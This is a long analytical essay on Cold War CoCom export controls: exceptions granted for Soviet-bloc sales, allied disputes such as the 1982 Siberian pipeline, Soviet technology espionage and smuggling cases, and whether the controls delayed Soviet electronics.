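Most of this equipment cannot have come through CoCom's exceptions. From 1971 to 1976 CoCom approved exceptions worth $752 million for all buyers and all goods, and much of that was for computers. Even if every approved sale had been for Kama River, over $500 million of the contracts would remain, presumably for goods that were not on the embargo list.

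A few important items for the plant were on CoCom's list. In 1972 the United States licensed five advanced milling machines, the first listed goods that American firms could sell to the project. Officials concluded that Swedish, West German and Italian firms made similar machines. They also noted that another CoCom member had already obtained exceptions for machines of this type.

In 1975 the United States licensed a large computer system to run the plant's foundry. Officials reasoned that other countries would supply one if American firms did not, and that Soviet managers needed the machine too badly to divert much of its capacity to weapons research. They drew up ten safeguards, which included keeping the supplier's staff on site for four or five years to report how the plant used its computer time. The company refused to let its employees collect this information, because Soviet authorities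 might accuse them of spying. As a compromise, a representative of the plant would send the US embassy monthly reports on the plant's own computer use, and the company would countersign them. GAO could not establish whether the final licence contained all the safeguards, because the Commerce Department could not find it.

The trucks did reach the army. Farnsworth (1980), in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, reported that a confidential Commerce Department memorandum had identified them among Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The CIA estimated that the armed forces had received 45,000 to 65,000 of the trucks by the end of 1984, or about 8–12% of the plant's output. The most common model carried eight tons, so a transport unit that used it in place of a five-ton truck could move 60% more without extra drivers or fuel.

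*Lawsuit to Discover Technology Shipments*, another column on Schlafly's site, goes further and reports that a CIA official told a House subcommittee that the plant was making armoured personnel carriers. The CIA's 1985 study concluded that the plant made no military vehicles except trucks, and no engines for tanks or personnel carriers. This later finding is more convincing because the analysts had examined what the plant's equipment could produce. The foundry could cast eight- or ten-cylinder engine blocks and was hard to convert to the twelve-cylinder engines mentioned in reports about armoured vehicles. The story may have started with a few experimental castings.

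The CIA judged that Western help brought the Kama River truck plant into operation at least five years sooner than would otherwise have been possible. It also expected the military's share of output to settle at 20–30%, about the same as its share of all Soviet trucks. Kama River was therefore mainly a civilian plant, but it did give the army bigger trucks several years early. An American refusal alone would probably have delayed those trucks by less than five years. When the United States embargoed the plant in 1981, Soviet buyers found most of what they needed in Western Europe and Japan, including a complete engine assembly line from Fiat.

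### Integrated circuits for Poland

A less famous sale is better evidence against the exceptions procedure. In March 1972 Nixon withdrew American objections to exporting integrated-circuit manufacturing equipment to Poland, despite opposition from the Defense and Commerce Departments. CoCom's approval opened the way for the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc, officially for television sets, calculators and small computers. This was probably the French sale that *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes as likely to have helped Soviet semiconductor makers.

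American officials suspected that the package contained American machines, which the seller could not lawfully re-export without Washington's permission. The documents listed the type and quantity of equipment but no brand names. Officials did not ask for the brand names because the country's delegate had always refused such requests. Visitors to Polish factories later reported seeing American equipment, some of it apparently with new labels. A senior Polish official admitted to an American team that Poland had acquired some of its equipment illegally.

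GAO found no proof that the approved supplier was responsible. If it was, the exception gave cover for diversion, because a crate of circuit-making equipment bound for Poland would normally attract attention, but not when CoCom had approved such a shipment.

### Why the exceptions grew

Much of the growth in exceptions was political. In the 1970s the United States used trade to improve relations with Moscow, and licensing officials knew this. According to the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier*, Nixon's administration worked within CoCom's system, so goods above the agreed limits needed special exceptions. Seeking exceptions was easier than persuading every member to rewrite the list.

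The list also became outdated between reviews, which took place in 1967, 1971 and 1974–75. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and CoCom sets its limit at twice the speed of an ordinary office machine. After two years, ordinary machines reach the limit. If the next review comes two years after that, every ordinary machine sold in the meantime needs an exception. Officials also anticipated changes to the list. They approved the milling machines for Kama River partly because the government was considering a proposal to remove such machines from the embargo.

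Between 1969 and 1976, the value of CoCom's exceptions rose from $19 million to $162 million, while the number of entries on its control list fell slightly, from 156 to 149. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that control lists grow over time and that this encourages suppliers to defect. A longer list would also produce more requests for exceptions, but it cannot explain this rise. The number of entries is a crude measure, though, since a single entry can cover every computer above a certain speed.

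Exporters had a strong reason to press for approval, because a refusal cost one company a known order, while any harm to security was uncertain and spread over whole countries. In 1978 an American company wanted to sell the Soviet Union the technology for coating metal parts, which was also useful in military jet engines. After the Defense Department objected, the company obtained a meeting with Defense officials, which was unusual, and told them that the buyer would not accept the package without the most sensitive compound. The department dropped its objection, on conditions that GAO later judged unenforceable.

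Members also had reason not to object to each other's requests, because an objection could bring retaliation. In 1978 the United States asked to sell a laser with welding equipment to a Soviet car plant. Another member objected because the United States had recently blocked that member's request to sell the same type of equipment to the same plant, and the United States withdrew its request. There is little direct evidence that members agreed to swap approvals, but the committee was secret, so they could have done so without leaving much of a record.

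In CoCom's early years, the Battle Act gave Washington its own reason to approve allied sales of controlled goods. Under the act, an ally could lose American aid for making such sales, but the president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security. The president could cite a CoCom exception as grounds for doing so. By agreeing to a sale in CoCom, the United States therefore avoided having to punish an ally. This helps explain why exceptions became an accepted practice, but not why they grew after 1967, when American aid no longer gave Washington much leverage.

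### Safety valve or leak?

Exceptions may have protected the embargo by making it tolerable to member governments. West German officials thought CoCom useful but wanted a more up-to-date list. French officials wanted to replace case-by-case discussions with general guidelines and make their own decisions under them. If the United States had insisted on refusing every listed item, these governments would probably have pushed to remove more items from the list or submitted fewer sales for review. When a government requested an exception, the other members at least heard about the sale beforehand and could ask for changes. American officials also feared that trying to make CoCom much stricter might destroy it.

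This defence is plausible, and the rarity of national interest exceptions gives it some support. But the low refusal rate could mean either that governments held back dangerous sales before they reached Paris or that CoCom approved dangerous sales along with harmless ones. Telling these apart would require knowing how many applications governments rejected at home and whether CoCom refused risky items more often than safe ones. Inspecting a random sample of the approved goods a few years later would also help. The exceptions were a safety valve if most of the goods were still being used as declared and the buyers could have found equivalents elsewhere, but a leak if many had gone to military users who had no other source.

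Later regret is weaker evidence. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) points out that officials may have knowingly accepted a military risk for political or economic reasons, or may have had no way to foresee it. A refusal might not have kept the technology from the Soviet Union, and a different licensing system might have made just as many mistakes. In seven of the eight controversial cases GAO studied, officials had considered the military risk before approving the sale. The eighth involved oil-exploration equipment whose processors could also help find submarines. Reviewers compared the system with the existing limits for computers and missed this use.

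The licences for metal coatings show how far the government's judgement could change without new facts. It revoked them in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, using essentially the same information it had used to grant them 21 months earlier. By then the company had handed over all the technical data.

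## What happened when CoCom's members disagreed?

CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, but each government issued its own licences, so a member could still approve a sale that the committee had rejected. Members seldom defied the committee openly, though in 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the stricter rules on trade with China. More often, they avoided bringing the committee sales that others might oppose. The United States usually tolerated this, but when it tried in 1982 to stop its allies' firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, the allied governments told the firms to deliver.

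### The stricter rules for China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members began to control trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. This gap, known as the China differential, widened in 1954, when members cut the Soviet embargo list from 265 entries to 170 without a matching cut for China. Firms could then sell the Soviet Union goods that they could not sell directly to China, and the Soviet bloc could pass them on. In Johnson's *Telegram 1244 from Geneva*, an American diplomat reported a Japanese ambassador's complaint that West European goods such as galvanised sheets were reaching China this way, while Japan was practically shut out of the trade.

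Britain proposed in January 1956 to end the differential within a year, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. The United States blocked every attempt to revise the controls, so members turned to exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that members sought exceptions for $3 million of embargoed goods in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. He concluded that this had seriously weakened the controls. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 1957 that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

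Caccia's *Letter From the British Ambassador* says that by April more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides had backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports. The United States offered to relax the China list if its allies made fewer exceptions and accepted some additions to the Soviet list, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Britain refused. In The Press' *Trade with China* (1957), a correspondent described the British view that the differential was "farcical" and expected the other 13 members to side with Britain against the United States.

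On 30 May, after three weeks of talks, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. According to Hansard, he expected most members to follow, and Time reported that Norway already had. The United States kept its own embargo on all trade with China but did not punish Britain. President Eisenhower told a press conference that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential between China and the Soviet bloc. Macmillan wrote to thank him (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*) and noted with relief that the split had caused little trouble in Congress or the press.

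The unanimity rule had let one member preserve controls that most of the others wanted to drop, but it could not make them apply those controls. The immediate harm to security was probably small. Britain still refused to sell China anything on the Soviet embargo list, and a minister said in Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China* that the government had made exceptions to that list only in very special circumstances or for trifling amounts. The CIA estimated that lowering the China controls to the Soviet level could save China about $35 million on prices and transport. But other members had now seen a government abandon a common rule without penalty.

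### Sales that never reached Paris

Members openly overrode a refusal, by declaring a national interest exception, only about 12 times in 30 years. But they could also keep a sale from the committee, so the low count doesn't prove that they usually accepted refusals. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, some governments did this because they decided that the rules did not require them to submit the sale, and others because they preferred to settle the matter directly with allied leaders.

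CoCom's members were supposed to agree most easily on exports such as combat aircraft, but Britain and France disagreed when Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Britain described the jets as "defensive". French officials thought the difference between offensive and defensive planes was academic, and warned that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was meant to protect.

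American businessmen complained more about France, and often cited its sale of semiconductor technology to Poland. American rules would not have allowed such a sale, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. But this was probably the sale that CoCom approved after Nixon withdrew the American objection in 1972, so it is a poor example of France acting alone. A better example is France's sale of machine tools to the Leningrad shipyard, which it made without asking the committee.

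Neutral countries had even more freedom, though neither Sweden nor Switzerland wanted a sale to cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the United States negotiated side deals with both, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea. Neutral suppliers also weakened discipline inside CoCom, because a member could argue that refusing a sale was pointless if a Swiss or Swedish firm would sell the same equipment. American officials used this argument when they licensed the ball-bearing machines and some of the equipment for Kama River.

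### Suspicions among the allies

In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment reported what officials and businessmen in four countries thought of CoCom. Interviewees within each country gave fairly uniform answers, though they were not a representative sample.

American officials said that CoCom worked surprisingly well for such an informal body. But many American executives believed that allied firms regularly broke the rules and that allied governments ignored it, though they offered mostly anecdotes as evidence.

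West German officials found American decisions hard to predict. They were puzzled when President Carter refused a licence for a Sperry-Univac computer in July 1978 and then reversed the decision in April 1979. They opposed turning CoCom into a formal organisation, because France would not publicly acknowledge CoCom and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo. They also feared that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union.

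One official in Paris said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." Officials from other countries named France as the most frequent violator. The French denied this and pointed to Britain.

Japan had copied CoCom's list into its own. It had little sympathy for tighter controls, but it could use the list as an excuse to refuse if China asked for ships or aircraft of obvious military value.

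The allies also suspected Washington of stalling re-export licences to help American companies. French firms often needed these licences because they built on American technology. French officials complained that Washington could delay a French sale while an American company supplied the same customer from a European subsidiary. The subsidiary, they said, escaped the stricter American rules and could offer European credit. They also accused CoCom members in general of objecting to the sale of a rival's product until they could make it themselves.

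A West German project aroused the same suspicion. In 1973 Kraftwerk Union agreed on terms to build a $600 million nuclear power station in Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom because the Soviet Union had never accepted international inspection of its nuclear plants. West Germany also feared that the United States might stop supplying it with enriched uranium. In 1976 Bonn announced that the project would not go ahead and blamed a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. Some observers thought the Americans had stopped it to help Westinghouse, which had been competing with Kraftwerk Union elsewhere.

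These cases are weak evidence of a deliberate commercial policy. A CoCom block on Kraftwerk Union's reactor would have made it hard for Westinghouse to sell one too. The Sperry-Univac computer was for TASS, the Soviet news agency, and the contract eventually went to a French firm. By 1979 Europeans were increasingly blaming slow procedures rather than sinister motives. The suspicion still did harm, because a government has less reason to respect an objection it thinks protects a competitor.

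### The Siberian pipeline

The United States had tried to stop a Soviet pipeline once before. In November 1962 it asked its allies to stop selling the Soviet bloc large steel pipe, which was needed to build the Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel existing contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan sold similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe making.

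Twenty years later the dispute was over a 3,000-mile pipeline from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) lists agreed and expected purchases that add up to about 30 billion cubic metres a year, most of it for West Germany, France and Italy. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow would threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the income on Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on OPEC oil, and their engineering firms needed the orders.

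Both sides had reasonable arguments. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) cites estimates that Soviet gas would make up about 30% of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5–6% of Western Europe's total energy. West Germany said it had almost complete backup supplies, but the other buyers did not yet have them.

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. NATO had planned sanctions in case the Soviet Union invaded, but had no agreed response to a crackdown by the Polish government. On 29 December Reagan announced sanctions on the Soviet Union, including a ban on exports of American oil and gas equipment, reportedly after giving the Europeans five hours' warning.

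The ban stopped General Electric (GE) from exporting rotors for the compressors that would push gas along the pipeline. European firms had contracts to build most of the compressors, and all of them relied on GE's patents. But one French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors itself under a GE licence.

For several months the State Department sought a bargain in which the United States would leave existing pipeline contracts alone if the Europeans restricted credit to the Soviet Union. France was to push for the credit limits in return for American help supporting the franc. The Defense Department opposed any deal, and Reagan did not honour the franc arrangement. The European Community meanwhile cut imports of about 60 Soviet products, which would reduce its purchases by only about $150 million.

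In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. Commerce Department specialists had argued that the original ban needed both extensions to block or delay the pipeline, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*. The legal basis for covering the licensees was their agreements with GE, in which they had promised to follow American regulations when they sold its technology, or products made with it, to third countries (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The ban also applied to contracts that firms had already signed.

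European governments told the firms to go ahead. Britain invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act, France ordered Creusot-Loire and Dresser-France to fulfil their contracts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt formally asked German firms to do the same, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire* reported. Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, had to break either French or American law, and it chose to ship.

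The United States barred Dresser-France and Creusot-Loire from buying any American goods or services. It barred John Brown Engineering, whose turbines a Soviet freighter had come to Glasgow to collect, only from American oil and gas technology. Two cabinet members had wanted this lighter penalty, according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, and an official warned that a full ban "could destroy the firm". By October, companies from France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had all defied the American embargo. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union.

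NATO's foreign ministers agreed in October to end the dispute quickly, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Siberian pipeline project*, 1982). Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in a radio address on 13 November. He announced that the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other energy sources. They would also strengthen controls on strategic goods, monitor financial relations with the Soviet Union and coordinate their export credit policies. France said it was not a party to the agreement.

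The Europeans kept their contracts and their gas. The United States got a pause in new gas contracts and promises to cooperate, but the State Department had been negotiating over credit before the June ban, so the ban probably gained little on credit. The administration had hoped to delay the pipeline by up to two years, but Edward Hewett, a Brookings Institution economist, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1982 that a significant delay was unlikely. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the Soviet Union could begin deliveries through existing lines. One later history describes the Soviet Union as "virtually unaffected" by the embargo.

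### The enforcement dilemma

Lind and Mastanduno see a general problem in such disputes. Undercutting occurs when a lenient member of a regime approves a sale that a stricter member has refused. The strict member's firms lose business, and the buyer gets the goods anyway. The strict member therefore applies its own law to foreign firms, usually on the grounds that their products contain its parts or technology. Allied governments resist, and their firms look for parts elsewhere, so the law reaches fewer products. The strict member must either tolerate the leak or act against it and lose some of its power to stop later ones.

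There is good evidence that firms in some member countries sold what other members withheld. British, Italian and Japanese firms sold the pipe that West Germany withheld in 1962–63, and firms in Western Europe and Japan supplied the Kama River truck plant after the American embargo of 1981.

Sometimes the strict state accepts its allies' looser controls instead of extending its own law. After 1957 the allies sold China goods that American firms could not, and Eisenhower accepted it. Lind and Mastanduno write that Washington generally deferred to its allies in the late 1950s and the 1960s. By 1982 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland had made American leaders much less willing to compromise.

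Allied resistance also depends on whether the allies accept the rule. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the United States was enforcing its own foreign policy, since CoCom did not forbid its members to sell the compressors. The Toshiba Machine sale, however, broke a rule that Japan and Norway had accepted. Both governments disliked the threat of American sanctions, but they punished the firms and tightened their laws. The allies also tolerated American re-export licences for decades, despite their complaints. The pipeline dispute is therefore better evidence of how allies respond when a state goes beyond the agreed list than of how they respond when it enforces the list.

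The pipeline dispute also cannot show whether firms remove American parts from their products, because the June ban lasted only five months and redesigning a product takes longer. Foreign makers of chip equipment now have to decide whether to do this, but Lind and Mastanduno's main evidence comes from the satellite industry. They write that extraterritorial controls encouraged foreign firms to "design out" American technology, and that American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005 as a result. The figures come from a 2007 US Air Force study.

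The timing fits, because in 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions, so a foreign satellite with a controlled American part generally needed American permission for re-export. But other things also changed. American firms were building large groups of satellites for telephone networks in the late 1990s, so 1998 may have been an unusually good year for them. The telecoms crash then cut demand, European manufacturers merged into larger companies, and exchange rates moved. Satellites are also expensive and few, so a handful of orders can change a country's share.

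A falling share does not necessarily mean falling sales. American sales would have dropped by 35% if the market had stayed the same size, but they would have risen if it had grown by more than 54%.

Market share is also an indirect measure of designing out. If a customer buys a French satellite instead of an American one to avoid licensing delays, the American share falls, even if the French satellite contains many American parts. American satellite makers probably lost some sales because of the controls, but the figures don't show how many, or to what extent foreign firms stopped using American components.

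A better test would compare the American content of European satellites before and after 1999, separating satellites that customers wanted to launch on Chinese rockets from the rest. American rules made Chinese launches especially difficult, so if American content fell mainly in the first group, the controls would be the most likely cause. If it fell similarly in all European satellites, the cause would be harder to identify, since manufacturers might have dropped American parts to avoid the rules or because European parts had become cheaper or better.

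## How much did the Soviet Union obtain, and did the controls still work?

Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet agencies collected more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and 400,000 technical documents. By an American estimate, the Soviet Union was still four to six years behind in microelectronics in 1985. CoCom's controls leaked badly, but they probably slowed the Soviet Union down. The size of their effect is hard to determine because Soviet industry was also poor at using the technology it obtained.

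### The shopping list

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, coordinated Soviet weapons development. Designers in 12 industries told it which Western machines and documents they wanted, and it turned their requests into lists for the intelligence services and other agencies. Entries listed the item, the industry that wanted it and a budget, and sometimes the firm or person that had it. One entry from the early 1980s was for an American memory-chip tester. Soviet agents obtained it, and engineers copied its design. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, puts the annual budget for these requests at about half a billion roubles, equivalent to $1.4 billion.

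The KGB had a department for scientific espionage from 1963 and upgraded it to Directorate T in 1970, according to Oleson (2024). The directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in a network called Line X. Military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their work. For several weapons industries, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests as the KGB did.

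The Soviet Union obtained some of this through ordinary purchases and reading. The State Committee for Science and Technology bought what it legally could and asked the intelligence services for the rest, according to CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). About 90% of the documents obtained were unclassified, and many came from conferences or public databases. Export licensing could do little to keep most of these documents from the Soviet Union.

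A separate programme acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment over about a decade, some of which were not subject to export controls. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran it, often through Western dealers who worked for a fee or commission. American officials identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions.

The trial of a smuggler named Bruchhausen showed how the dealers worked. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he ran companies under different names from the same office. One bought the equipment and another shipped it, declaring a fraction of the price and disguising the contents. An associate told manufacturers that the goods were for use in Arizona or Alaska.

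Other dealers shipped about $11 million worth of computers and related equipment through Austria to East Germany in 1986. American officials thought the equipment had probably gone on to the Soviet Union, but conceded that the shipments had violated no laws, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported.

### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. In 1981 he began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000, including summaries of what the directorate had obtained and still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

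Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, describes the results in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA. Vetrov had named more than 200 Line X officers, and NATO countries expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources. Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Weiss also writes that he proposed supplying Line X with products designed to fail, and that the CIA got faulty turbines into a gas pipeline and defective plans into chemical plants. He calls the operation a great success, though the idea was his own. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1985.

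The CIA released its first public report on Soviet technology collection in April 1982. The report defined technology to include materials, machines and finished products as well as know-how, according to the text in a Congressional Research Service (1982) collection. The 1985 update was far more detailed. It named no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at one in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, writing "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

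Many of the 1985 figures appear to come from the VPK's annual reports, which added up evaluations by the ministries that received the goods. These figures are better evidence than customs seizures because they count what arrived. The ministries' estimates of how much the goods had helped them are less reliable. The 1985 paper warns that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, though it describes the totals as conservative.

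The sources also seem to disagree about how often the collectors succeeded. According to the 1985 paper, they met about a third of the VPK's requests each year, at least in part. Weiss says Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. Both could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet 56% of a given year's requests within two years and 70% within three.

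The 1985 paper treats the fact that two-thirds of Soviet requests went unmet as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had some effect. They probably did, but requests can also go unmet because agents are busy or money is short. But about 76% of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant had probably been under some kind of Western control.

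### Seven VAX computers

Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s and controlled more than 75 firms in six countries. According to Time, he was on a government list of forbidden high-technology customers from 1981. Between 1981 and 1983 he still used a company he controlled to buy two VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of their American manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. American officials assumed the computers had gone to the Soviet Union but could not prove it.

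In 1983 Mueller tried to send seven more VAXes. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that his dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany bought them in the United States, and that Digital apparently delivered them to South Africa. Some of the equipment was on the Swedish container ship Elgaren when it approached Hamburg in November for a seven-hour stop.

American officials warned West Germany one day before the ship arrived. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant because the evidence was too thin, but three appeal judges reversed the decision while the ship was in port. The authorities detained the equipment on 9 November, according to a letter of thanks from US Treasury Secretary Regan (1983), *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*.

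More of the equipment had reached Sweden. Police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend and stopped them on the Monday, an hour before they were due to leave. The VAX was a general-purpose computer, and the 1985 paper says that the Soviet Union valued it for designing chips. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* exaggerated when it called the cargo "a complete US missile guiding system".

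The Pentagon later swapped the seized machines for an old US Air Force IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. According to Tech Monitor, a sign in the new computer centre dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

The seizure probably gained some time. Soviet engineers copied American computers so that they could run foreign software and spend less time finding faults. According to notes filed under the initials JMC in a Stanford computing archive (1985), even a six-month delay in getting the newest VAX would matter, because Soviet engineers would have to copy the older models they had already smuggled in and update the copies later.

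### Why seizures don't give a leak rate

In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), the agency's director, William Casey, cited the VAX seizure as a success. He added that Mueller's firms and others had already got "much larger quantities" of computing and electronic equipment past the controls.

Seizure counts alone are not enough to estimate how much smuggled equipment got through. If customs officers seize seven computers and catch half of all those smuggled, another seven got through. If they catch one in ten, 63 did. A rise in seizures is also ambiguous, because smugglers may be sending more or officers may be catching more. Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China have the same problem.

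To calculate the leak rate, one would need to know both how many computers were smuggled and how many the buyer would have bought without the controls.

Agencies that publish estimates often have a stake in them. The Christian Science Monitor's *East bloc illegally tried to acquire critical Western technology* reported the Pentagon's claim that the illegal exports the United States stopped in 1985 could have saved the Soviet military as much as $12 billion over ten years. A large figure made the Pentagon's enforcement work look valuable and supported its case for stricter controls. KGB officers had a similar reason to exaggerate what they had stolen.

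Other incentives push estimates down. An official who approved a sale has little reason to look for evidence that it went wrong, and a manufacturer may lose a good customer by asking where its goods went. Intelligence agencies may keep quiet to protect a source. The count was low in the early 1970s partly because nobody was looking. Weiss recalls that American intelligence had no instructions to track technology theft then, and that officials responded to his warnings by saying there was "no evidence".

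### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The main estimates differ a great deal:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of the Pentagon's export control effort | 1978 | US lead of two to five years in electronics, partly because of controls |
| Casey | 1984 | Soviet lag in microelectronics down from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | Western lead in microelectronics down from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 |
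| Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser | 1994, looking back | Soviet lag of 15 years in computers and microelectronics |

At the middle of each range, the 1985 estimate implies that Soviet industry was at the American level of 1964 in 1975 and at the level of 1980 in 1985, covering 16 years of American progress in ten. Imported equipment could explain some of that speed, and the 1985 paper attributes most of the gain to it. But the estimates may also compare different things. A country can make a few advanced chips in a laboratory years before its factories can make them reliably in bulk. Sagdeev was also thinking of whole computers, and he saw the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer as the most striking sign of backwardness.

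Mountain's figure is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later one, since his estimate of the lead in 1978 is less than half the 1985 paper's figure for the mid-1970s. He was also assessing a policy he ran. Philip Hanson, who wrote a major study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. This is a careful judgement rather than a measurement, and it does not include an estimate of how many years the embargo added to the lead.

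### Did CoCom or the Soviet economy cause the delay?

Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory. As evidence, he says visitors to Russia after the fall of the Berlin Wall found a society that looked like early-1950s America. This is weak support, because a planned economy could have fallen that far behind in consumer goods without any embargo. Marks himself writes that the controls were much more effective because the communist countries chose to trade little with the West.

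Supercomputers are stronger evidence that the controls worked. In 1974 President Nixon prohibited exports of the most powerful computers but allowed exports of somewhat better ordinary ones. According to Weiss, who led the study behind this decision, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design and Soviet engineers could not build such a machine themselves.

There is less evidence that CoCom made technology much more expensive. According to the 1985 paper, Soviet buyers paid their dealers "lucrative, but not outrageous prices". Delay and unreliable supply may have hurt them more than the cost.

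*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that controls probably mattered but gives more weight to the Soviet Union's failure to absorb the technology it obtained. Soviet factory managers had to meet quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss one. They also had few direct links with firms in other industries that could supply parts. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology.

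Secrecy and rivalry made this worse. According to ChinaTalk, Soviet archives show a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. JMC (1988), a later file in the Stanford archive, adds that the KGB insisted on keeping stolen technology secret, which stopped Soviet engineers from discussing it with each other. The 1985 paper found that military research projects used only about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents that the VPK's collectors obtained.

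The Soviet chemical industry provides some of the best evidence for Lind and Mastanduno's view. It imported a lot of Western equipment, but Hanson found that it still depended on foreign suppliers. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Soviet industry could evidently stay behind even when the West was willing to sell it equipment.

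The argument is less convincing for weapons, which were CoCom's main concern. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of radar development. Lind and Mastanduno themselves describe the Soviet military as reasonably capable of innovation, because it had priority for money, equipment and talented engineers.

The two explanations also overlap. A lawful buyer can usually get training, spare parts and repairs from the manufacturer, but a smuggler's customer often can't. Some dealers installed and serviced what they smuggled, and Toshiba Machine sent its own staff to Leningrad, but this support was harder to arrange for smuggled goods. The controls may therefore have caused some of the Soviet failure to absorb technology. One could check this by comparing how long Soviet factories took to get lawfully bought and smuggled machines of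 the same type working.

### Leaking and failing

A control leaks when a barred buyer gets some of the goods it covers, but it fails only when the buyer gets enough of them, soon enough, to do what the control was meant to prevent. Whether CoCom failed depends on its aim. As Lind and Mastanduno point out, CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival for four decades. But it may have worked if the aim was only to preserve a Western lead in electronics. Even the most worried American officials thought the West still led in 1985.

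Suppose a Soviet ministry wants 100 machines for a new chip factory and would buy them all this year. Smugglers can deliver only 30 a year, and Soviet firms make none. In the first year the leak is 30%, and the factory can run at only 30% of its planned output. It gets its hundredth machine in the fourth year, when Western factories may already be using a newer model. The control has leaked every year, but it has still delayed the full factory by about three years.

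The same leak would do far more harm if the ministry needed only 25 machines to make chips for its missiles. It would have enough within the first year, even though the control had blocked 70% of what it wanted to buy. If engineers only wanted to copy the machine, one would be enough, provided they could work out how to build it.

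## Did the Wassenaar Arrangement close CoCom's gaps?

The Wassenaar Arrangement mostly did not close CoCom's gaps. It brought in countries that had supplied the Soviet bloc from outside CoCom, but it dropped CoCom's veto, so a member can sell what another has refused to sell. Its members agreed on which goods to control but often disagreed about which buyers to worry about. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they have struggled to agree on the goods as well, because Russia is a member and every change to the control list needs its consent.

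### What the members agreed to

CoCom's members decided in November 1993 that an embargo aimed at the East no longer made sense. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without being members, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks on a successor in 1994. Russia and four of its former allies joined them in September 1995. The new arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members, and India became the 42nd in 2017.

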